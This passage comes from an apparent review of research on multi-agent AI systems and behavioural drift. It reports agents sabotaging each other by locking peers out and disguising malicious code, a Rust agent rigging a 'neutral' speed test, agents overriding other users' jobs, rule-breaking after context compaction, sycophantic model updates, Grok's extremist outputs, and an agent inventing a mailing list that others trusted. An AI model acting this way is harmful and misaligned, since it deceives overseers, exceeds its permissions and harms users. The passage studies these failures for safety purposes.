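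The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager splits the work among programmers who approve each other's code. In one, the team had to build a news recommender using data in which false stories attract more views. In the second, it had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. These tasks needed no judge, because the researchers could run the finished program and count the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

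The table shows how much the scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed when a team replaced a single agent:

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

The bank's request produced one of the largest differences. In their summary of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering them refinancing, and added a plan for satisfying regulators.

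Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a top ethics score, but on the original scale of 1 to 7 the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals, compared with 2.92 with them. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so the individual ratings are rough, but the difference is large.

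The transcripts suggest how teams come to overlook ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering who might be harmed. When other agents objected, their colleagues often ignored them and left them out of later emails.

Some of the damage came from error. In one run of the recommender task, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. The agents had failed to compare their work, but someone who saw only the recommendations might have concluded that the team valued views over truth.

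The gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the recommender task. Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini teams were often less useful than single agents because they failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap occurs in some realistic cases, which their evidence supports.

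### When nobody checks the whole system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) returned to the two software tasks to find out why teams do worse. They tested five Claude models. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and with no conflicting goals.

Their version of the sepsis task sets two targets that no program can meet together. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least

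$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore have to choose which target to miss, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the recommender task, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

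The near-disappearance of the sepsis gap with Opus 4.5 was therefore not the start of a steady improvement. An insurer also can't assume that if a model's teams behaved well on one job, they will behave well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act because each leaves the problem to someone else. To test this, they had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these things less often than single agents did.

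They then estimated how much of the gap these differences could account for. Averaged over the five models, single agents led teams by 24.1 points on the sepsis task. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program reduced the lead to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for whether an agent noticed the harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether an agent tried to fix it reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84% of the gap.

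This calculation doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers decided whether a team or a single agent did the work, but they didn't control whether anyone tested it, so something else may have affected both the testing and the final score. In the recommender task, the same analysis explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility is a weak explanation there, though a good one for the other task.

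The researchers also tried several remedies. In one, the project manager makes one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In another, the manager writes a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Gain, sepsis | Share of sepsis gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing | Gain, recommender |
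|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either, perhaps because each could still leave the checking to the others.

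The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. More caution raises the safety score but may not make the system better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case at a cost of $4,000 each. If an insurer used such a document to prevent wrongful refusals, it would also need to check how many invalid claims the system had started to pay.

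A similar remedy worked in the consultancy tasks. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored higher on ethics than single agents. But a lead makes a system depend more on one component. In these experiments, the lead ran on the same model as its colleagues, so the results don't show how well a team would do if its lead's values had drifted.

### One agent for each user

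Agents that share a system often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for a limited resource but leave room for compromise. It compared a coordinator (a single agent serving every user) with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
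|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes before a release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or made travel bookings, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

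In the computing task, larger teams were less active. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a company that measured only the total could end up rewarding agents for overriding other users.

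Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without messaging succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with it in the same scenarios. Agents without messaging could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

In the group orders, agents often acted before they had read their messages. In at least 94% of runs, the user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, blocking the purchase until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% of reruns with no change. When only a lead agent could place the order, just 47% did.

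Adding a lead improved the Claude teams' results on the computing task at every team size. The main problem in that task was that nobody set priorities for the shared budget, which a lead could do. Some of the benefit may have come from the lead's instructions, which said to spend the budget where it would do the most good, whereas the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the hardest release queue scenario, adding a lead without written guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38% of the best achievable value. Telling the agents which changes mattered most helped far more than adding a lead. Opus 5 teams that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one that also dropped the least important change.

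The coordinator could also see every user's request, an advantage that didn't come from being a single agent. But missing information can't explain the whole gap. In the harder clinic scenarios, where details about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case already had all the relevant facts for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book properly.

### Three agents, three programming languages

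In *Worse Together*, agents could often satisfy most of their users by compromising. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment where such compromises were not possible. Three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

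With every model tested, the agents quickly mistook each other's ordinary work for deliberate obstruction. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and they did so while trying to complete their tasks.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. It labeled an ending "force" if one agent settled the matter by locking the others out, "passivity" if all but one refused to continue, and "truce" if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

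*When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 98% of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 61% and 60% of episodes ended by force. Dozens of the two models' other episodes never settled, and the rest ended in passivity or a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

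The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict with an attack, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative and can act forcefully sooner. For an insurer, a ten-minute lockout could leave claims half processed even if the agents later apologised and restored access.

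A truce may also fail to give the owner what it wanted. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, though the owner may not have cared about speed. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other agents gave up their users' instructions.

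The experiment had no comparison group in which all three agents had the same target language, so it can't show exactly how much of the sabotage came from the conflicting instructions. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a game together. Agents running on the older models often produced clashing code and abandoned it, but Anthropic does not report any attacks between them. This suggests the conflicting instructions mattered a great deal, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

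Using three copies of one model may also have made matters worse, since copies tend to make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that, with some models, groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different number.

### Structure, instructions and values

These designs can separate three sources of harm. Shen and Srinivasan and their colleagues held the model and the goal constant and changed how the work was divided, so their main results measure harm from team structure. Anthropic's agents had the same model and similar roles but incompatible instructions. *Worse Together* combines differences in structure and instructions, because its teams differ from the coordinator both in structure and in whose request each agent receives.

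Harm from differing values would arise if agents had the same task and instructions but weighed the task's aims differently. For example, the assessor and the customer-facing agent might both have instructions to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones, but disagree about what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Value drift would cause this kind of harm, which is the least tested of the three.

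Shen and colleagues ran the closest test in another experiment, using 90 consultancy teams that differed in size, structure and roles. Some agents had ordinary prompts, and others had prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics. Adding even a few agents encouraged to ignore ethics to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value. The best-performing teams were those that no other team could beat on business or ethics without scoring worse on the other. In each of these teams, all the agents had the same kind of prompt.

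The result suggests that mixed values can make a system less useful as well as less ethical. But a prompt to ignore ethics is an instruction, and it is as blatant as the prompts in *ValueFlow*. The teams also differed in several other ways, so values may not explain the whole pattern. The writing team with the altered planner is another partial test, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone would be harmed.

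The sources of harm can also interact. When Shen and colleagues told every agent to ignore ethics in the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients in danger, while teams were more willing to discharge them. In the recommender task, the same instruction made single agents about as unethical as teams. The harm from an instruction therefore depends on how the agents are organized, and the same may be true of drift. If so, the 3 points attributed to the assessor's drift in the opening example would apply only to that arrangement of components.

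Uneven updates can create conflicting instructions even if no component's values change. Suppose the insurer edits the orchestrator's prompt to require a decision on every claim within a day, but the assessor's prompt still tells it to wait for missing documents. The two components would obstruct each other. Restoring the orchestrator's earlier prompt would fix this, but restoring an earlier model would not.

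A direct test of differing values would keep every role and prompt the same and replace one component's model with a version that further training had made slightly stricter. Comparing that team with the original would measure the harm from the new priorities. Making the same replacement in a single agent would show whether the team had made that harm larger or smaller.

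## Simulations and long-run tests of drift during use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers themselves created the differences between components by training, prompting or dividing up the work. A system that nobody retrains could still change, because the text its models take as input keeps changing. In some of the studies below, researchers let changes arise from use, while in others they tested whether agents gave in to pressure. Many of the studies found that a component had become worse at its job, which is easy to mistake for a change in its priorities.

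### A simulated decline

The most specific figures on gradual drift come from *Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath. Rath simulated 847 workflows, of which 412 were in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Each workflow had between 5 and 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127, and the first 20 interactions served as a baseline for the rest.

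Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs; reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; their order; their settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed per handover; adherence to roles |
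| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; human interventions |

The index is the weighted sum of the four group averages, calculated over rolling windows of 50 interactions. An agent counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable is based on a looser cut-off of 0.85. In the simulation, the index at first falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, an index that starts at 0.94 passes 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119, so using 0.75 instead of 0.85 roughly doubles the time to onset. A window that begins after the baseline is not full until interaction 70, so a median of 73 would mean that about half of the drifting agents passed the cut-off almost as soon as anyone could measure them.

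The paper also reports that agents completed 87.3% of tasks in stable workflows and 50.6% in drifting ones. The index itself defines these groups, with stable workflows scoring above 0.85 and drifting ones below 0.70. Since new errors, disagreements and human interventions all lower the index, the low-scoring group would contain the workflows with more of these problems even if nothing had changed over time. A better test would measure drift early in a workflow and success later.

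The more basic problem is that Rath ran no agents and instead modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulation's settings determined which answers counted as correct, and therefore also how quickly drift appeared and how much harm it did. The observation windows of up to 18 months mentioned in the paper's limitations section are periods of simulated time. The figures illustrate a hypothesis about drift and do not measure how common it is.

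Even in a real system, the index would be a poor measure of values. Suppose the insurer's assessor starts resolving every doubt against the customer but uses the same tools and writes reports of the same length. If all three measures of response consistency fell by half and nothing else changed, the index would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, well above the alarm level. Deliberately replacing the assessor's tools could lower the index by up to 0.25 without changing the assessor's priorities.

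### Memories that decay under a fixed model

Tests of real models show that an agent can deteriorate while its weights stay fixed. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduced AgingBench, which follows an agent through a long series of conversations and checks what it still knows. The main tests covered 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens (fragments of text), and ten kinds of memory. They measured four mechanisms of "aging":

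- **Compression**: the memory drops a fact when it writes or rewrites its notes.
- **Interference**: the fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out.
- **Revision**: a fact has changed, and the agent gives an old version.
- **Maintenance**: an operational event, such as replacing the model that writes the memory, destroys facts that would otherwise have survived.

The table shows results for four kinds of memory running on gpt-6-luna:

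| Memory | Facts missing at the end | Fall in accuracy on stored facts, in points | Changed facts answered with an old version | Extra facts lost after replacing the writing model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, searched when needed | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0 |
| Notes the agent manages itself | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Memory that consolidates its own entries | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

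All of these are losses of competence, since the tests measure recall of facts such as a budget or a supplier's name. These losses can still make components diverge. If the insurer's assessor searched a full history and its customer-facing agent relied on a running summary, the assessor would tend to quote outdated facts and the other agent would forget facts altogether, even if both used the same model. Some of these errors would look like changed values. For example, an agent might enforce a missed deadline and seem callous because its summary had dropped a note that the customer was in hospital.

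The errors are also hard to see. In the tests with a searchable history, gpt-4o-mini rarely answered that it did not know, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

The maintenance results are the most relevant to uneven updates. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the memory but kept the model that read it. In one case, a consolidating memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than the same memory without the replacement. Even a stronger model can cause this loss, because some models that are stronger overall discard more when they rewrite a memory. An insurer that upgrades one component could therefore lose facts that another component relies on.

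An agent's memory can lose rules as well as facts. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the older part of a conversation with a short summary to save space. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked it to do what the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Models that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time.

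In 81 runs that other models checked, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had dropped. This is constraint drift, but it requires no change in the agent's priorities, because the rule is no longer in its context.

Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general norms such as protecting passwords, which models have also learned in training. In a test on company rules, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserves. They rose by 50 points when a user had given the rule, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Two of the insurer's components could therefore receive the same rule at the same time, and one might stop following it within hours while the other still did.

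Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summariser clearly affects the failure rate more than the agent does, but both matter. Changing the summariser moves the average rate by up to 51 points, and changing the agent's model moves it by up to 26. Chen nevertheless concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of violations across models fell from 28% to 7%.

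### Debates that wander from the problem

Groups of agents can also get worse within a single conversation. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents with different expert roles discuss a problem for seven rounds and vote on an answer after each. If $M_r$ is the quality of the answer after round $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in that round is

$$F_r = M_r - M_{r-1}$$

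A debate has "problem drift" when these changes add up to a negative number over a series of rounds. It recovers if the answer later returns to its earlier quality. The results for Llama 3.1 70B varied greatly by task:

| Task | Debates that drifted at some point | Share of those that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Summarising news | 74.6% | 19.0% |
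| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several steps | 6.6% | 18.5% |

The scoring method probably explains much of this contrast. The writing tasks use a continuous measure of similarity to a reference text, so a slightly worse choice of words counts as drift, whereas a yes-or-no answer has to flip. The rates also leave out debates that improved. On MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge, 8.7% of debates ended with a worse answer than they had after the first round and 4.0% with a better one, a net loss of 4.7 percentage points.

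Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked the faults they saw, sometimes several in one debate. They found a lack of progress in 60 debates, poor feedback in 45, a lack of clarity in 43 and failure to follow the task in 35. In 29 they found no clear fault, perhaps partly because each excerpt covered only two rounds. Agents usually agreed on an answer within the first two rounds, then kept suggesting small changes that made it worse.

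These are failures of competence, with one possible exception. Some agents seemed to put their assigned roles' preferences above the instructions, but those preferences came from their prompts. The tasks also included moral questions, on which 8.2% of debates ended worse than they began. But the score measures agreement with an answer key, so poor reasoning could lower it as easily as a change in values.

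### Goals under pressure

Tests of goal drift come closer to measuring priorities. The simulated investment fund in which Menon and colleagues studied handovers comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They tested agents that had profit as their goal and were pressured to cut emissions, and also tested the reverse. Their main score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2.

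Under pressure, the four models tested had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when their goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. The prompts in these tests only stated the goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also said to ignore the competing goal completely. Some of the drift under the simpler prompts may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, as when a fund manager told to pursue profit also listens to the fund's investors.

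Arike and colleagues also tested why agents struggled to return to their main goal after temporarily pursuing another. Replacing the first phase with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so conversation length was not the main cause. Agents drifted more after a history in which their own replies were nonsense, which suggests they copy patterns from their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

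The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the newer ones in the handover study barely drifted under the same pressure. However, an agent's own history could still keep it on an old goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched. If the insurer edited two components' prompts in the middle of a case, one might adopt the new goal while the other kept the old one.

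*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic work. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. For example, the instruction told the agent to skip repeated security checks to save time, and the comments warned that skipping them was dangerous. GPT-5 mini never broke this instruction at the start, but by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It seldom broke the instruction when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

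The models drifted in different directions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped following an instruction to export raw user records when the comments favoured privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed that instruction, but stopped following the opposite instruction to anonymise the records when the comments favoured usefulness. Components built on these models could drift apart in the same codebase, depending on their instructions and the comments they read.

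Saebo and colleagues separated priorities from competence better than the other studies. One check searched the code for violations, and another used a language model to look for signs that the agent had planned them. The two checks gave consistent results for GPT-5 mini's move towards security. In a different test without pressure, violations increased over time but the language model found no signs of planning, so the agents may simply have lost track of the instruction.

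GPT-5 mini's result is therefore good evidence that an agent's expressed priorities can change during use without retraining. But the researchers supplied the pressure, and the number of comments grew as the tasks went on, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of more persuasion.

### Habits learned from harmless work

An agent with a memory can pick up a new priority without anyone arguing for it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied agents that change themselves as they work, and examined the model, memory, tools and workflow separately. In one experiment, a customer service agent remembered its past conversations and the ratings that simulated customers gave it. Its behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received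 a high rating, and had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

An insurer should worry about this kind of value drift. The agent had started to put its ratings above its employer's interests, with no decline in its understanding of customers. The evidence is thin, though, because with ten queries each changed answer moves the result by 10 points.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or employers in more than 60% of cases with these memories, and in none without them. The result shows how strongly past success can influence an agent, but the test did not measure how often real work produces such one-sided memories.

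Shao and colleagues tested changes to memory and workflow on the same set of requests for harmful code:

| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful code produced before | Harmful code produced after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over 3 rounds | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

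Refusals fell by 45 percentage points when the memory changed and by 31 when the workflow changed, but the workflow change removed a larger share of the initial refusals (85%, compared with 45%). The two systems also used different models, and a round of gathering experience is not comparable with a round of redesigning a workflow. The figures therefore can't show which part of a system drifts faster.

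The final workflow had the model make three attempts at each task and then choose among them. The choosing step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most complete piece of malicious code. The system became less safe although the model inside it had not changed, so a probe set given only to that model would not have detected the change.

In agents that trained themselves on tasks they had created, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In the tool tests, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it for another acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This result is harder to interpret because the agents mostly failed by overlooking security flaws, which is a lack of competence, and because the tests had no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

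More recent work suggests that agents apply remembered requests too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to skip it on high-stakes tasks too. A request for kindness led them to approve incorrect work. Agents in the claims system could likewise apply the note "customer is trustworthy, skip receipts" to many customers instead of one. The paper's experiments used mostly one family of models and fairly short tasks.

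An agent's behavior can get worse over time for reasons other than its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a test on a stream of emails in which agents with a memory behaved less safely as time passed. Agents without one did too, because the emails had changed. To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each copy on the same cases. An insurer whose assessor refused more claims each month would need a similar comparison before blaming the assessor, since the claims might have become weaker.

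### Steady decline or sudden change

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested real agents that learned only from harmless tasks. Their safety fell almost immediately, then levelled off without recovering, although it fell further in runs of more than 800 steps. Real agents therefore do not consistently follow the accelerating decline in Rath's simulation.

An agent's manner can change even sooner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation at many checkpoints in 57 real coding sessions. They then gave models the copied conversation as context and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might answer "Python". Some models changed almost at once and others after tens of steps. Across the sessions, the change was present at the first checkpoint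 and then declined slightly.

This is a change of manner, and naming a favourite language does not show that a model would treat anyone differently. The size of the change is also uncertain. The main judge model scored Claude Sonnet 5's average shift at 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the five judge models' scores differed even in the direction of the shift. Their scores were more consistent on which models shifted most. In a later test, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so two components could sound quite different after reading the same conversation.

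Compaction did not restore the original manner. The average shift changed by only 0.03 points across 169 compactions. Together with Chen's results, this means that a summary can drop a rule but keep the tone of the conversation, so an agent could seem the same to a customer before and after it lost the rule.

A monthly probe set would suit a slow decline, but a single refund or compaction can change an agent between two tests. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked one agent in commercial use for months and found that its stability score moved in three steps. Two coincided with software releases. The third came in late May, and nothing in the change log explained it. The paper does not attribute the third step to the agent alone, because a change in the agent's work or in how it was rated could have had the same effect.

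## Incidents and observations from deployed systems

A stability score can show that an agent changed without showing why. A company investigating its own failure can inspect the system and sometimes identify the part that changed. The largest of the failures below happened during a company's internal tests and another happened in a public demonstration, but nobody set up any of them to study drift.

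Outside researchers noticed early that a model could change while keeping the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. The June versions had started to put formatting marks around code, so a program that ran the model's answers directly could fail even though nobody had edited the program. The researchers saw only the outputs and could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

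### Updates to ChatGPT and Grok

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own.

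In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on each of two new ones, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on each new one. If engineers add one new signal with 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they add both, with 20% each, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though each change would pass a test on its own. OpenAI names only one new signal, so the real interaction must have been more complicated.

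OpenAI did not test for flattery before the launch, and the tests it did run did not catch the problem. A small trial with users went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it.

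OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, then restored the previous model, which took about a day. The restoration was in effect a version swap test of the whole model, and it gives good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it does not show which change within the update was responsible. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

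If the insurer's customer-facing agent had received an update like this while its assessor stayed on an older model, the agent might have told claimants they were right just before the assessor rejected their claims. The insurer might also have had no warning. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail.

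In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the software around the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that the trouble began with an update to "an upstream code path" on the night of 7 July. xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model, and that old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering. The two accounts are consistent if the updated code assembled the prompt.

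According to xAI, the model stayed the same and a leftover instruction changed its behavior. But the instruction can't be the whole cause. It directed Grok to match the tone of other posts, and a model with a stronger disposition against Nazi slogans would have refused when those posts were extremist. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt, which dealt with the instruction but not with the model's tendency to follow it that far.

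Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, described a related incident a week later. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI had already removed the faulty code, but the results of the fault were still online for Grok 4 to find. xAI then changed the prompt again.

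### A mailing list that did not exist

Shared records can mislead a group of agents even when none of the agents has been updated. In the AI Village project, as Willison describes it, the nonprofit Sage gave four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. The project later included agents running on models from several companies. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list, and the other agents accepted the list as real once it appeared in a shared file.

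The agent that made the mistake, o3, was well placed to spread it. AI Digest, the site that follows the project, describes o3 as the Village's infrastructure custodian, which built the trackers and forms and documented nearly everything in precise session recaps. Other agents had good reason to rely on records like these, and a precise entry about something imaginary would have been hard to tell from a real one.

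This is an example of shared-understanding drift, in which a group of agents' shared beliefs move away from the facts over time while the agents continue to agree with each other. It differs from value drift, which is a change in priorities. The agents' goals could have stayed the same while they worked towards them with a list that nobody had.

Comparing the agents with each other would not reveal this kind of drift. If every agent's confidence that the list exists rises from 0% to 90%, the gap between any two of them is zero before and after. Using models from different companies also gives little protection, because any model can read a plain sentence in a shared file, whereas the hidden number associations that transmit preferences between agents are specific to a model.

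Suppose the customer-facing agent in the claims system writes "photos received" in the shared memory when the customer has sent none. The assessor approves the claim, the orchestrator sends the payment, and the monitor finds the decision consistent with the file. Only someone who looks for the photos will discover that they don't exist.

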